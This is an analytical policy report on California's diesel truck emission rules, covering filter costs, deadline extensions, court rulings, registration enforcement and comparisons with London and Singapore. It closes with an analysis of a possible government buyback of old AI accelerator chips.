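Suppose a company with several trucks owns a heavy tractor with a 2003 engine. Heavy Duty Trucking's *CARB Deadlines Looms For Trucks and Buses* (2012) carried the regulator's early December reminder that trucks with engines from 2000 to 2004 would probably need filters from 1 January 2013. Under the standard schedule, the company can fit a filter and run the tractor until the end of 2020. It can also buy a used truck with a later deadline, an option described in regulation slides on the trade site WorldSweeper, or buy a truck with a 2010 engine.

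The regulator's documents give rough prices for all three. CARB's *Costs and Cost Methodology* puts an installed filter at $15,000 or $19,000, depending on the engine. Lindner and colleagues put a six-year-old tractor with a built-in filter at $35,000 and the old truck's trade-in value at $5,000. One freight company in the 2010 staff report normally paid just under $45,000 for a three-year-old truck after trade-in.

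| Choice in January 2013 | Cost | Legal until | Cost per year of legal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a filter | $15,000 | End of 2020 | About $1,900 |
| Buy a used tractor with a 2007 engine | $30,000 after trade-in | End of 2022 | $3,000 |
| Buy a used truck with a 2010 engine | About $45,000 after trade-in | No end date | Depends on how long it lasts |

Running costs and the age of the engine reduce the filter's advantage. CARB's totals imply upkeep of roughly $300 per filter per year, and a filter can raise fuel use by about 2 percent. At 60,000 miles a year and 6 miles per gallon, that is another 200 gallons a year, or about $740 at the $3.69 a gallon that CARB assumed. In 2021 the company also still has an 18-year-old engine, whereas a newer truck would have needed fewer repairs and might still have some resale value.

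A buyer choosing the third option has to check the engine plate, because the engine is typically a year older than the truck. A 2010 truck may well have a 2009 engine, which owners had to retire by 2023.

Under the 2008 schedule, the same tractor needed a filter in 2012 and a 2010 engine in 2016. The filter would have cost $3,750 a year over those four years, more per year than the newer used tractor. At these prices, and ignoring upkeep and resale, a filter is cheaper only if the owner can use it for more than five years. A retrofit order can therefore work mostly as an order to replace the machine if the owner will get only a few years' use from the retrofit. CARB's model of a concrete company assumed that the company would replace a truck early rather than fit a filter a year before the truck was due to be replaced.

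The company could also keep the old tractor for very occasional use, or sell it out of state.

### The earlier rule for port trucks

CARB had approved a separate rule in December 2007 for drayage trucks, which carry containers and other cargo to and from ports and rail yards. These were often the oldest trucks on the road and worked close to crowded neighbourhoods. Starting in January 2010, the rule barred pre-1994 engines and required filters on engines from 1994 to 2003. Engines from 2004 needed a filter by 2012, and those from 2005 and 2006 needed one by 2013. Starting in January 2014, every drayage truck needed an engine from 2007 or later.

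An owner who fitted a $15,000 filter for the first deadline could use that truck at the port for only four years. In 2010 CARB staff proposed dropping the 2014 deadline, which would have given retrofitted trucks another six years, but it stayed in place.

Some carriers avoided the rule by using a clean truck to bring a container out of the port and then passing it to a dirty one nearby, a practice truckers called "dray-off". This was a form of leakage, since the old trucks kept working just outside the gate. The 2010 proposals included a ban on dray-off. The statewide regulation made the practice less attractive as its deadlines began to apply to those trucks.

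### What it cost owners

CARB calculated the regulation's cost as what owners would spend beyond their normal replacements. It expected the amendments to cut that cost by about 60 percent.

| | As adopted in 2008 | As amended (2010 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $5.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Cost in the first five years | $3.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost per ton of soot and other particles avoided | $92,000 | $88,400 |
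| Cost per ton of nitrogen oxides avoided | $3,520 | $3,400 |
| Premature deaths avoided by 2025 | 9,400 | 3,500 |

The estimated number of deaths avoided fell partly because of the amendments and partly because staff had switched to a newer method and allowed for the recession.

The amended regulation cost about $3,000 per vehicle on average, but owners who already bought new trucks on a regular schedule paid almost nothing. In one group of California fleets with four or more trucks, CARB expected no extra cost for fleets whose trucks averaged up to three years old, about $6,500 per truck for those averaging six to ten years, and more than $20,000 per truck for those averaging over 20 years. A mandate costs the owners of the oldest machines the most, and they are often the least able to borrow.

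Lindner and colleagues considered an owner-driver who trades in a 1993 truck for a $35,000 tractor and borrows $30,000 at 12 percent, which costs about $700 a month. After allowing for fewer repairs, depreciation and higher insurance, they estimated that the driver would be $100 to $200 a month worse off for five years. A business with steady work could afford that, but they assumed that a lender would approve the loan. They had too little financial data to test whether fleets in general could absorb the cost, though they expected many to pass it on through freight rates.

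### Orders compared with grants

California was also paying owners to clean up old engines. Its Carl Moyer Program spent $170 million on about 7,500 engines in its first seven years, an average of roughly $22,700 each. That average is somewhat more than the price of a filter, but the programme also covered boats, locomotives and farm pumps, and many grants paid for new engines.

Costs per ton are harder to compare, because CARB divided the regulation's cost between the two pollutants. At $92,000 per ton, the particles account for about $3.2 billion, and at $3,520 per ton, the nitrogen oxides account for $1.7 billion. Assigning the whole $5.5 billion to one pollutant would raise the cost per ton to $159,000 for particles or about $11,500 for nitrogen oxides.

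Federal estimates for retrofits alone are lower. The Environmental Protection Agency calculated a cost of $12,000 to $50,500 per ton of particulate matter for school buses and about $28,000 to $70,000 for one class of trucks. Its estimates include oxidation catalysts, which are simpler than filters, while California's figure includes the cost of replacing trucks early.

The cost per ton of pollution a grant avoids depends on how much sooner the truck is replaced. Changes proposed in 2008 would have let the Carl Moyer Program pay up to $75,000 towards a truck that met the 2010 standard. Suppose, hypothetically, that the new truck emits one ton less of nitrogen oxides a year than the old one. The old truck would have to be a heavily used one, since the average vehicle under the regulation emitted little more than a quarter of a ton in 2010. A $75,000 grant would then cost $37,500 per ton if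 it brought the replacement forward by two years, but about $10,700 if it brought it forward by seven. The lower figure is slightly less than the regulation's cost per ton when its whole cost is assigned to nitrogen oxides.

A grant offered alongside a mandate adds emission reductions only in the years before the deadline, unless it pays for a larger reduction than the law requires. China's payments for scrapping trucks early likewise add reductions only in the years before the trucks reach their age limit. California's grant rules generally required owners to act early. The grant costs above measure government spending, part of which is a transfer rather than a cost to society.

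California did not have enough money to replace the mandate with grants. It had set aside $360 million from a bond issue for trucks outside the ports, and the Carl Moyer Program had at most $140 million a year to spend across all types of engines. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged that this money would not cover most of the regulation's cost.

### What researchers measured on the road

All these estimates assume that filters and engines work as intended. A Berkeley group including Chelsea Preble, Robert Harley and Thomas Kirchstetter tested this by sampling the exhaust plumes of individual trucks as they drove past. They measured black carbon, the main component of diesel soot, and matched each reading to the truck's engine.

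*Effects of Particle Filters and Selective Catalytic Reduction on Heavy-Duty Diesel Drayage Truck Emissions at the Port of Oakland* (Preble, Dallmann and colleagues, 2015) compared port trucks in 2009 and 2013. The share with filters rose from 2 to 99 percent, and the median engine age fell from 11 years to 6. Average emissions per unit of fuel fell by 76 percent for black carbon and 53 percent for nitrogen oxides.

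The trucks would hardly have become five years younger in four years without the rule, so the rule and the grants that accompanied it probably caused most of the change. Filters don't remove nitrogen oxides, so the fall in those emissions must have come mainly from newer engines. Nitrogen dioxide emissions rose, especially from older engines with retrofit filters, as expected from the chemistry of passive regeneration.

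Later measurements were less encouraging. Preble, Cados and colleagues (2018), in *In-Use Performance and Durability of Particle Filters on Heavy-Duty Diesel Trucks*, studied several thousand trucks at the port and at the Caldecott Tunnel, a road tunnel near Oakland. Engines from 2010 or later emitted over 90 percent less black carbon than unfiltered engines from 2004 to 2006, but engines from 2007 to 2009 emitted only 65–70 percent less. Emissions from the 2007–2009 group had risen by at least half within a year or two.

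At the port in 2015, high-emitting trucks from that group made up 7 percent of the fleet and produced 65 percent of its black carbon. On average, each emitted about 25 times as much as the average truck in the rest of the fleet. These engines had filters from the factory, so the result shows that filters can wear out or fail on working trucks. It is little help in judging how retrofits compared.

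A few trucks with failed filters can emit most of a fleet's soot because a working filter removes nearly all of it. Suppose 100 trucks each emit 100 units of soot without a filter and one unit with it. If two filters fail completely, those two trucks emit 200 units and the other 98 emit 98, so 2 percent of the trucks produce two-thirds of the soot. The total is still 97 percent lower than it would be without filters.

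*California's Clean Diesel Program* (Cackette and Shao, 2021), a review for the International Council on Clean Transportation, cites a similar projection from CARB. In that projection, malfunctioning trucks produce 65 percent of the fine particles and 47 percent of the nitrogen oxides from the state's heavy diesel trucks in 2031. These figures are modeled rather than measured, but the Oakland readings make the one for particles plausible.

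### Failed filters and the regulator's reply

Truck owners complained that retrofits clogged and took trucks out of service. According to Cackette and Shao, CARB attributed some filter failures to poor engine maintenance and cited this as one reason for relaxing the filter deadlines in 2014. Poor maintenance can destroy a filter, but old engines also tend to burn more oil, and the regulation put filters on engines up to 17 years old, so some of these failures were predictable.

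Owners also have a weak incentive to maintain a filter, because it costs them money and uses fuel, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A cracked filter may even let exhaust flow more freely, so a driver has little reason to report it. CARB inspectors check for such failures with a quick roadside test. They rev a stationary engine and measure how much light the smoke blocks, and a truck with a filter fails if the figure reaches 5 percent. Cackette and Shao report a 4 percent failure rate for CARB's roadside inspections, but these also cover older trucks, tampering and warning lights, so it is not a failure rate for filters.

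Newer trucks could also have faulty emission controls. CARB's road tests found widespread failures of the catalysts that control nitrogen oxides in engines made by Cummins. In August 2018 the company began recalling the catalysts in its medium and heavy engines from 2010 to 2015. The recall affected more than 500,000 vehicles nationwide, according to CARB's *Truck & Bus Regulation*. Many were new enough to meet the regulation's final requirement, which was based on the engine's model year. An owner could have scrapped a working truck, bought one with a 2010 engine and complied fully, yet the replacement could have emitted far more nitrogen oxides than its certificate allowed.

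## Deadlines, extensions and enforcement

If a state postpones its deadline, an owner who fitted a $15,000 filter on time gains nothing from having complied, while a competitor who waited keeps the money longer and can charge customers less in the meantime. Each extension also gives owners a reason to expect another. California extended its truck deadlines three times between 2010 and 2014, and a court later struck down the last extension. In 2020 the state began refusing to register trucks that did not comply.

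### Why waiting can pay

Suppose an owner would have to borrow the $15,000 at 12 percent, so that waiting a year saves $1,800 in interest. If the deadline holds and inspectors catch the truck, the owner pays a $5,000 fine and must fit the filter at once, which wipes out the saving. If *p* is the chance that the deadline slips and *q* is the chance of getting caught if it holds, the expected gain from waiting is:

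$1,800 − (1 − *p*) × *q* × $6,800

The $6,800 is the fine plus the lost saving.

| Chance of getting caught | Gain from waiting if the deadline is sure to hold | Gain from waiting if it has an even chance of slipping |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $440 | $1,120 |
| 50% | −$1,600 | $100 |
| 100% | −$5,000 | −$1,600 |

When the chance of getting caught is only 20 percent, waiting is cheaper for the owner even if everyone knows the deadline will hold. At 50 percent, the owner complies if the deadline is firm but waits if it is doubtful. When the owner is certain to be caught, complying is cheaper even if the deadline may well slip.

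Many Californian owners seem to have reasoned this way. Shortly before the registration check began, FreightWaves' *California emissions law brings “catch me if you can” era* quoted Bruce Tuter, who managed CARB's compliance outreach, as saying that many people had told him, "I'll do something when you catch me."

Owners who comply early take on a cost that their competitors avoid. The filter on the 2003 tractor in the previous section cost about $1,900 a year over eight years, plus roughly $1,000 a year for upkeep and extra fuel. At 60,000 miles a year, that comes to about 5 cents a mile, so a haulier without a filter can charge that much less.

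### Three extensions in four years

CARB adopted the first amendments in December 2010, when the recession had left hauliers short of work and credit. CARB expected the later deadlines to cut the cost of compliance by about 60 percent. But it estimated that the cost per ton of soot avoided would fall by only 4 percent, so almost all of the expected saving came from cleaning up less pollution. Some of that pollution had already disappeared because the recession had reduced truck traffic.

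The 2010 amendments also expanded credits for fitting filters early, buying cleaner trucks before the rules required them, and reducing the size of a fleet, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Truckers Get More Time to Meet California Emission Rules* (2010). A truck with an early filter could count towards the requirement for another truck in the same fleet, which helped a company with ten trucks but not an owner with one. Nobody challenged these amendments in court.

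The next important deadline was 1 January 2014, when small fleets had to bring their first truck into compliance. In November 2013 CARB announced that it would not penalise owners until July if they had made a "good faith" effort. Heavy Duty Trucking's *CARB Gives Break to Fleets Making 'Good Faith' Efforts to Meet Regulations* (2013) lists the actions that qualified: signing an agreement to have a filter fitted, ordering a truck that already had one, or applying for a loan and being either approved or refused.

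Of the 260,000 trucks registered in California that needed filters, about 140,000 already complied and another 100,000 were using existing options to delay their deadlines. About 20,000 still needed filters by the end of 2013, and 15,000 of those belonged to fleets of three trucks or fewer.

CARB's board first approved further amendments in April 2014 and adopted the final version that November. As staff first proposed them, the amendments gave small fleets another year for their second truck and another two years for their third. Trucks that stayed in areas with cleaner air got one more year to meet the first requirement and four more to meet the last. CARB also raised the mileage limits for exempting little-used trucks. Owners who had already fitted filters could keep those trucks longer before needing a newer engine.

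### The small operators' case

The main argument for delay was limited access to credit. CARB staff told the board that small fleets usually had the least access to capital. A large haulier can borrow against its other trucks, while an owner-driver whose bank refuses a loan may have to stop working. Staff also expected compliant used trucks to become cheaper over time, so a later deadline would both postpone and reduce the cost of replacement.

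Public money could meet only part of the need. In 2013 the state had $30 million in grants for small fleets, which would have paid for 2,000 filters at $15,000 each, while 15,000 of those fleets' trucks still needed a filter or replacement. The state had recently put another $20 million into a loan programme for small businesses.

A firm deadline will not make an owner who can't borrow comply any sooner. This is a strong argument for helping such owners, but a weaker one for a general extension, which also benefits owners who could have paid. Better access to loans would have addressed the problem more directly and given other owners less reason to wait.

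### The Lawson case

John R. Lawson Rock and Oil, a trucking company in Fresno, had already spent money to comply. In May 2014 the company and the California Trucking Association sued CARB to overturn the new amendments. The trial court ruled in their favour in 2016, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the result on narrower grounds in *John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, Inc. v. State Air Resources Board* (2018).

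California's environmental law requires an agency to study a project's effects before approving it. CARB said it had not approved anything until the board voted in 2014, after staff had published their analysis. The court held that CARB had in effect approved the changes in November 2013, because it had told owners they could use the planned options immediately and promised them extra time if the final version differed. After that, CARB could not keep the existing rule unchanged, because it had already given up several months of enforcement.

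CARB replied that every agency can choose which violations to pursue. The court agreed that CARB had this power, but said that CARB could not use it to avoid the environmental review.

The court also found that CARB should have studied the extra pollution more fully. Lawson and the association used CARB's figures to argue that emissions in 2017 would exceed those under the existing rule by 21 tons of nitrogen oxides and 1.1 tons of soot a day. These amounts were roughly 2 and 1.4 percent of the state's emissions from road vehicles. CARB answered that the difference would almost disappear by 2018 and that California would still meet its 2023 target. The court decided that even a temporary increase could be significant, so CARB had to examine it publicly.

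The economic part of the ruling addressed the early compliers' complaint. California law requires an agency to assess how a regulation affects competition, but CARB had compared Californian hauliers only with those from other states. Companies that had paid for filters told CARB that competitors without them were undercutting their prices, and some businesses warned of bankruptcy. CARB replied that it had tried to balance fairness to these companies with flexibility for others, but the court found no analysis in the record to support this.

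The ruling still allows California to extend a deadline if CARB first studies who will gain, who will lose and how much more pollution there will be. The court also let CARB compare pollution under the amendments with actual pollution at the time, not with what it would have been if everyone had obeyed the rule.

The final decision came in January 2018, more than three years after the board adopted the amendments. CARB's *Truck & Bus Lawson Lawsuit* warns owners that the decision affects any fleet using the 2014 options. Owners who had relied on the extension could therefore lose it, and those who had relied on the original deadline had already lost the advantage of complying early.

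### Refusing registration

CARB first enforced the regulation through detailed audits, which led to large penalties for a small number of fleets. According to Transport Topics' *CARB Truck and Bus Regulation Compliance Declined in 2015*, CARB found most cases before 2015 through field inspections, tips and complaints, and some of the owners it investigated turned out to be complying.

In January 2018 CARB began comparing vehicle registrations with its compliance records to find suspect trucks. An owner who could not show compliance received a notice of violation, and CARB could block the truck's registration. CARB's *2019 Annual Enforcement Report* (2020) says that over two years staff reviewed 45,968 vehicles, issued notices for 32,293 and blocked the registration of 23,673. They collected about $5.2 million in penalties, or about $160 per notice, so owners probably cared much more about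 losing their registration.

A state law signed in April 2017 made these blocks automatic from January 2020 by requiring the Department of Motor Vehicles to check that a truck complies or is exempt before registering it. The Western States Trucking Association had sued unsuccessfully to stop the original regulation, but it supported the check. Its director of governmental affairs, Joe Rajkovacz, told FreightWaves, "If I have to comply, everybody should comply." He said most of the remaining non-compliant trucks belonged to small businesses, and he expected the construction industry to lose 20 percent of its trucking capacity.

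CARB's *2020 Annual Enforcement Report* (2021) gives a compliance rate of 98 percent for heavy trucks registered in California at the end of 2020, compared with 66 percent for the state's trucks in 2016. Trucks registered in other states are a useful comparison because they also had to follow the regulation but did not face the registration check. CARB's counts imply that about 71 percent of them complied in 2016.

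| Year | Trucks registered in California | Trucks registered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 66% (77% according to CARB's 2019 report) | About 71% |
| 2019 | 88% | 86% |
| 2020 | 98% | 88% |

The 2019 and 2020 figures are for trucks above 26,000 pounds, while the 66 and 71 percent may also include lighter ones.

Compliance among California trucks rose by 10 percentage points in the first year of the automatic check, compared with about 2 points among out-of-state trucks. Both groups faced the same new deadlines in January 2020. This suggests the check added about 8 points, or roughly a quarter of the total increase since 2016.

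The cause of the earlier increase is less clear. CARB credits its enforcement drive, and the timing fits. CARB blocked about 4,400 registrations in 2018 and nearly 20,000 in 2019, while compliance rose from 79 to 88 percent. But compliance among out-of-state trucks rose by about 15 points between 2016 and 2019, even though California posed no threat to their registration. Normal replacement of old trucks may therefore explain much of the increase in both groups. Some Californian owners may also have acted because they knew the automatic check was coming. CARB had sent certified letters to 69,425 Californian owners.

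These comparisons are approximate. CARB knows which out-of-state fleets operate in California but not which of their trucks enter the state, and it calls the 88 percent figure a worst-case estimate. According to its *Enforcement Data*, CARB estimates compliance from registrations and model years, assuming that an engine is usually one year older than its truck.

A truck that loses its registration may also drop out of the statistics. Suppose 88 of 100 registered trucks comply and the state refuses to register ten of the other 12. The compliance rate rises to 88 out of 90, or about 98 percent, although nobody has bought a cleaner truck. The ten old trucks could be in scrapyards, in other states, or still on Californian roads without registration. Driving without registration was probably uncommon, because 96 percent of the trucks inspected in 2021 complied with the regulation (CARB, *2021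 Annual Enforcement Report*, 2022).

Having the required equipment doesn't guarantee that it works. In a large random sample of trucks cited in the same report, about 6.5 percent exceeded the limit on exhaust smoke.

### Out-of-state trucks and the 2023 deadline

California cannot refuse to renew a registration in Nevada, so it also holds companies responsible for the trucks they hire. Coca-Cola paid $145,000 for failing to check whether 63 carriers it hired between 2015 and 2017 complied, and for sending out port trucks that broke the rules. CARB's *2024 Enforcement Executive Summary* reports a $3.2 million settlement with Amazon Logistics for failing to check the trucks it hired. This liability gives large customers a reason to refuse old trucks, wherever the owner registered them.

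Since 1 January 2023, nearly every truck in California has needed a 2010 or newer engine. Tuter estimated in 2019 that about 200,000 trucks registered in California would fall out of compliance on that date. Owners who had already paid to fit filters to older engines had to pay again for newer engines, usually before 2023.

CARB now tells owners that neither its staff nor its board members can grant extensions beyond those in the regulation. An owner whose truck fails the check can get a 90-day temporary permit after paying the registration fee. CARB's *Truck & Bus Manufacturer Delay Extension* describes one remaining option, for owners whose replacement truck or engine arrives late. They must have signed a binding purchase contract by 1 September of the year before the deadline, and must stop using the old truck once the replacement arrives. These terms are much stricter than those of the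 2013 delay, which was open even to owners who had been refused a loan.

The 2017 law that created the registration check also protects owners from later rules. It generally prevents CARB from using a new regulation to force out a truck until at least 13 years after its engine's model year, or up to 18 years if the truck has not yet covered 800,000 miles. Buyers therefore know the minimum time they will be able to use a truck, but the state can't act faster if it later decides the trucks are too dirty. In a 2025 report to the Legislature, CARB said these limits had restricted its ability to reduce emissions.

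### Buying ahead of a standard

Some fleets avoid a new standard by buying trucks just before it begins, and those trucks may pollute at the old rate for many years. A scrappage subsidy can also bring purchases forward, but it can take old vehicles off the road sooner.

In *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) found that sales of the heaviest trucks rose sharply just before the 2007 federal emission standard took effect and then fell by a similar amount. Industry analysts cited by Heavy Duty Trucking (2007) estimated that fleets bought around 55,000 trucks early, with large haulage companies buying the most. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that heavy-truck production in the United States and Canada also rose, by 20–23 percent, in the six months before the deadline for an earlier standard.

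A small change in timing can have a large effect on pollution. Suppose a company's current truck and a new truck built to the old standard each emit 10 kilograms of soot a year, while one built to the new standard emits half a kilogram. If the company buys a truck six months before the new standard takes effect and keeps it for 15 years, it will emit 150 kilograms. Keeping its current truck for those six months and then buying one that meets the new standard would reduce the total to about 12 kilograms over the same period.

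The consultancy ERM (2022) disputes that early buying is common. It examined the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014 and found no effect on manufacturing employment. Its models of production and sales showed some significant changes but did not generally support the idea of early buying. Three environmental organisations, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists, commissioned the work. The industry analyst Kenny Vieth dismisses the conclusion as nonsense in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022).

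The two sets of results cover partly different vehicles. ERM included medium-sized trucks, whose buyers may respond less, so an increase among the heaviest trucks could be hard to see in its totals. The evidence for early buying in 2006 is fairly strong, because the sales study and the industry estimates both indicate it, but the evidence that fleets buy early before every new standard is weaker.

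Early buying may also be one reason official forecasts prove too optimistic. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compares the Environmental Protection Agency's assumptions about the 2007 standards with what had happened by 2022. The agency underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. But the comparison also covers scrappage, mileage and emissions per truck, so the gap does not measure early buying alone.

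A rule for trucks already in use can reduce the benefit of buying an old model just before a new standard begins. California required heavy trucks with 2006 engines to have a filter by 2014 and to leave service by 2022, only a year before trucks with 2007 engines had to. The rule could not have discouraged buyers in 2006, because California did not adopt it until 2008. To discourage these early purchases, a government would have to announce the end date for old models before the new standard begins.

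### Paying owners to act before the deadline

A grant takes extra vehicles off the road only in the years before the law requires their removal, so its value depends on whether the deadline holds and whether owners obey it. If a state pays $30,000 to replace a truck that must leave service in three years, it pays $10,000 for each year of use avoided. If the truck has only one year left, the same grant costs $30,000 per year avoided.

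California's Carl Moyer Program funds only emission reductions that go beyond what the law requires, so it excludes many of the owners who most need help. An owner-driver who can't get a loan often discovers the problem only when the deadline is close.

If the state then postpones the deadline, a grant it has already paid becomes better value. In the example, with a two-year extension, the $30,000 prevents five years of use, at $6,000 for each year avoided. But other owners also learn from the extension that they can wait, perhaps for a grant of their own.

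The calculation also depends on how many owners comply. Suppose 30 percent would ignore the deadline for three years. A grant paid a year before the deadline then avoids an average of 1.9 years of use (1 + 0.3 × 3), so the cost falls from $30,000 to about $15,800 per year of use avoided. California's late grants to small fleets in 2013, when many trucks still lacked filters, may therefore have prevented more pollution than the legal deadlines suggest. But if owners learn that breaking the law makes them better candidates for a grant, fewer will comply on time.

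London combined scrappage grants with a daily charge when it extended its Ultra Low Emission Zone to the whole city in August 2023. Drivers whose cars don't meet the zone's standards pay £12.50 for each day they drive them in the zone. Seven months before the extension, the city began offering grants of up to £2,000 for scrapping such cars, at first to people on certain benefits. It later opened the grants to all Londoners, and ended the scheme about a year after the extension.

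London charged the cars rather than banning them, so even after the charge began, a grant could remove a car that would otherwise have stayed in use. How much driving that prevented depended on the owner. Someone who commutes by car 230 days a year would pay £2,875 in charges, so many would replace their cars without a grant if they could afford to. Someone who drives once a fortnight would pay only £325 a year and might keep the car for years without a grant. A grant is more likely to change the occasional driver's decision, but scrapping that car prevents little pollution. The best people to target were frequent drivers who couldn't afford a replacement, which is a good reason for London's original focus on people on benefits.

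### Singapore's expiring right to run a car

Singapore sets a deadline for each car at purchase. The buyer needs a certificate, sold in regular auctions, that gives the right to run the car for ten years. When it expires, the owner must deregister the car or pay to renew the certificate for five or ten years, at a price based on recent auctions. Owners can scrap or export deregistered cars, so some continue running in other countries.

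A car buyer in Singapore knows from the start when the right to drive the car will expire, and can decide how much to pay accordingly. A Californian who bought a truck in 2003 had no such warning. In Singapore an owner who does nothing loses the right to drive the car, whereas before 2020 a Californian who did nothing could often keep driving until an inspector noticed.

Singapore also encourages owners to give up their cars early by letting those who deregister a car before it is ten years old get back part of a registration fee paid when it was new. The government reduced this rebate in 2026, which weakens the incentive. For example, an owner who values keeping a car beyond its tenth year at $15,000, after paying for renewal, would give it up for a $20,000 rebate but not for $10,000.

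These rules control how many cars people own as well as how old they are. The auctions limit the number of certificates, so the price of renewing can rise far above what an old car is worth. A country without such a limit would have to set the renewal price itself, and owners would have a reason to campaign for a lower one.

### California's later truck rules

CARB has since introduced Clean Truck Check to find trucks with faulty emission controls. It began with roadside monitors in January 2023. If a truck appears to emit too much, its owner has 30 days to submit a passing test. All owners had to report their vehicles and pay an annual fee by the end of 2023, and regular testing followed. CARB's *California's Clean Truck Check is in effect* (2025), a notice published that December, says the programme covers most vehicles above 14,000 pounds on the state's roads, including new vehicles and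 those whose owners have only one. Owners who do not comply can have their registration blocked.

Emissions testing addresses a weakness of the earlier regulation, which relied mainly on engine age and whether the truck had a filter. A truck with a 2010 engine and a broken filter could pass a records check but should fail an emissions test.

The state's attempt to replace diesel trucks with electric ones has gone much less smoothly. CARB adopted the Advanced Clean Fleets regulation in April 2023 to move suitable fleets towards zero-emission vehicles. Its rules for private companies applied to port trucks and to "high priority" fleets, meaning those with at least 50 trucks or $50 million in revenue.

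Federal law normally prevents states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the Environmental Protection Agency can grant California a waiver. In December 2023, just before the private-fleet requirements began, CARB said that it would not enforce them until it received one. Trucking Dive reported that CARB also warned companies not to use the delay to add more diesel trucks. Under an agreement described by the Pennsylvania Motor Truck Association, CARB kept the right to remove non-compliant trucks that fleets added after 1 January 2024. This was meant to keep companies from benefiting from the delay, but the threat depended on CARB eventually getting the waiver.

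CARB withdrew its waiver request in January 2025, before the federal agency decided on it, and agreed later that year to begin repealing the requirements for private and port fleets. Companies that had bought diesel trucks during the delay could keep using them. Companies that had already paid for electric trucks to meet the rule had to compete with those diesel owners, much as Lawson had competed with owners of unfiltered trucks in 2014.

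## What a paid buyback of old AI accelerators would buy

In a buyback of AI accelerators, a government would pay companies for chips they already own, then destroy the chips or move them to a site it can inspect. No government appears to have tried this. The vehicle programmes show which quantities would determine the result, and published data on the chips provide some of them. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

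### The chips already sold

Nvidia began shipping the A100 in 2020 and its successor, the H100, in late 2022. The H100 and the H200, a 2024 update with more memory, belong to the Hopper generation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025, for about $100 billion. Epoch itself estimates 4.3 million, by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices.

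A100s are harder to count, because Epoch's records start in 2022. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from computing hardware and related services in the year to January 2023, when the A100 was still its main product. At $10,000 to $15,000 each, that equals at most 750,000 to 1.1 million A100s, not counting those sold in earlier and later years. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from the investment firm Air Street's publication Air Street Press, counts 460,904 Hopper chips and 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks. An A100 also does roughly a third as many operations per second as an H100, so Hopper chips hold most of the two generations' combined capacity.

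To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch for a world total of 20.2 million chips, but that number matches Epoch's total in H100-equivalents. Hopper chips sold outside China therefore make up about a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, though it thinks many of those sold by 2023 are still in service.

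New chips arrive quickly. Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which appears to use Epoch's data, shows that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and Google shipped 976,000. With AMD, Amazon and Huawei, the total was about 4.5 million, or 1.5 million a month. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. If shipments followed that trend, they reached about 4.5 million a month by October 2026. Few of the new chips are Hoppers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, has largely displaced them.

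Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership of old Nvidia chips is probably less concentrated, because Google has about a quarter of the world's capacity and almost four-fifths of that is in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's finance chief has said the company's five largest cloud customers account for a little over half of its data centre revenue, which is a better guide to who owns the H100s than the 71 percent figure.

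### How fast the chips lose value

Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour at the peak and $2.10 on 17 December 2025, while an A100 cost $1.35. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by the technology lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, uses these figures to argue that companies are wrong to spread the cost of their chips over five or six years in their accounts. Nvidia replies that old chips move on to less demanding work, sold first by companies that train new AI models to companies that only run existing ones, and later used for general scientific computing.

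Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough such buyers. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data centre equipment a year, far more than the buyers of used chips could absorb. Used chips also need power, cooling and people who can run them, and most of the companies able to buy them are trying to sell their own. A new generation comes out roughly every year and lowers the price of the last one.

The essay also makes the stronger claim that rents have fallen to little more than the cost of running the chips, which looks overstated. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch puts a data centre's total consumption at roughly twice the rating of its chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs about 14 cents an hour, a fifteenth of the rent. Staff, buildings and networking add to the cost, but they would have to be very expensive to use up the rest. The older A100 is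 also still in demand, since it rents for 64 percent of the price of an H100 while doing about a third of the work.

Kshirsagar's point about power is stronger. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can earn more by running newer chips on it, because they do far more work per watt. An H100 in perfect condition may then be worth almost nothing to its owner, although it would be useful to a company with spare power.

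AI chips seem to last well. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware failures. At that rate, fewer than 3 percent would fail in six years. Commercial operators might work their chips harder, but the low rate suggests that they usually retire chips because newer ones are more competitive, before the old ones wear out. Epoch assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years.

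### Less computing, or fewer chips in unknown places

A government might want a buyback for either of two reasons, and a programme that serves one can be useless for the other.

A buyback might aim to reduce the total computing available for AI. Success would then be measured in H100-years avoided, regardless of who owned the chips. An H100-year avoided is one H100-equivalent kept out of use for a year when it would otherwise have been working, minus any computing that replaces it.

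A government might instead want to know where the chips are, for instance to enforce export controls or a treaty. Success is then measured by the number of chips that the authorities locate through the buyback and would not have found otherwise. Buying 10,000 H100s from a well-known Microsoft data centre would add nothing to that number, because the authorities already know where those chips are.

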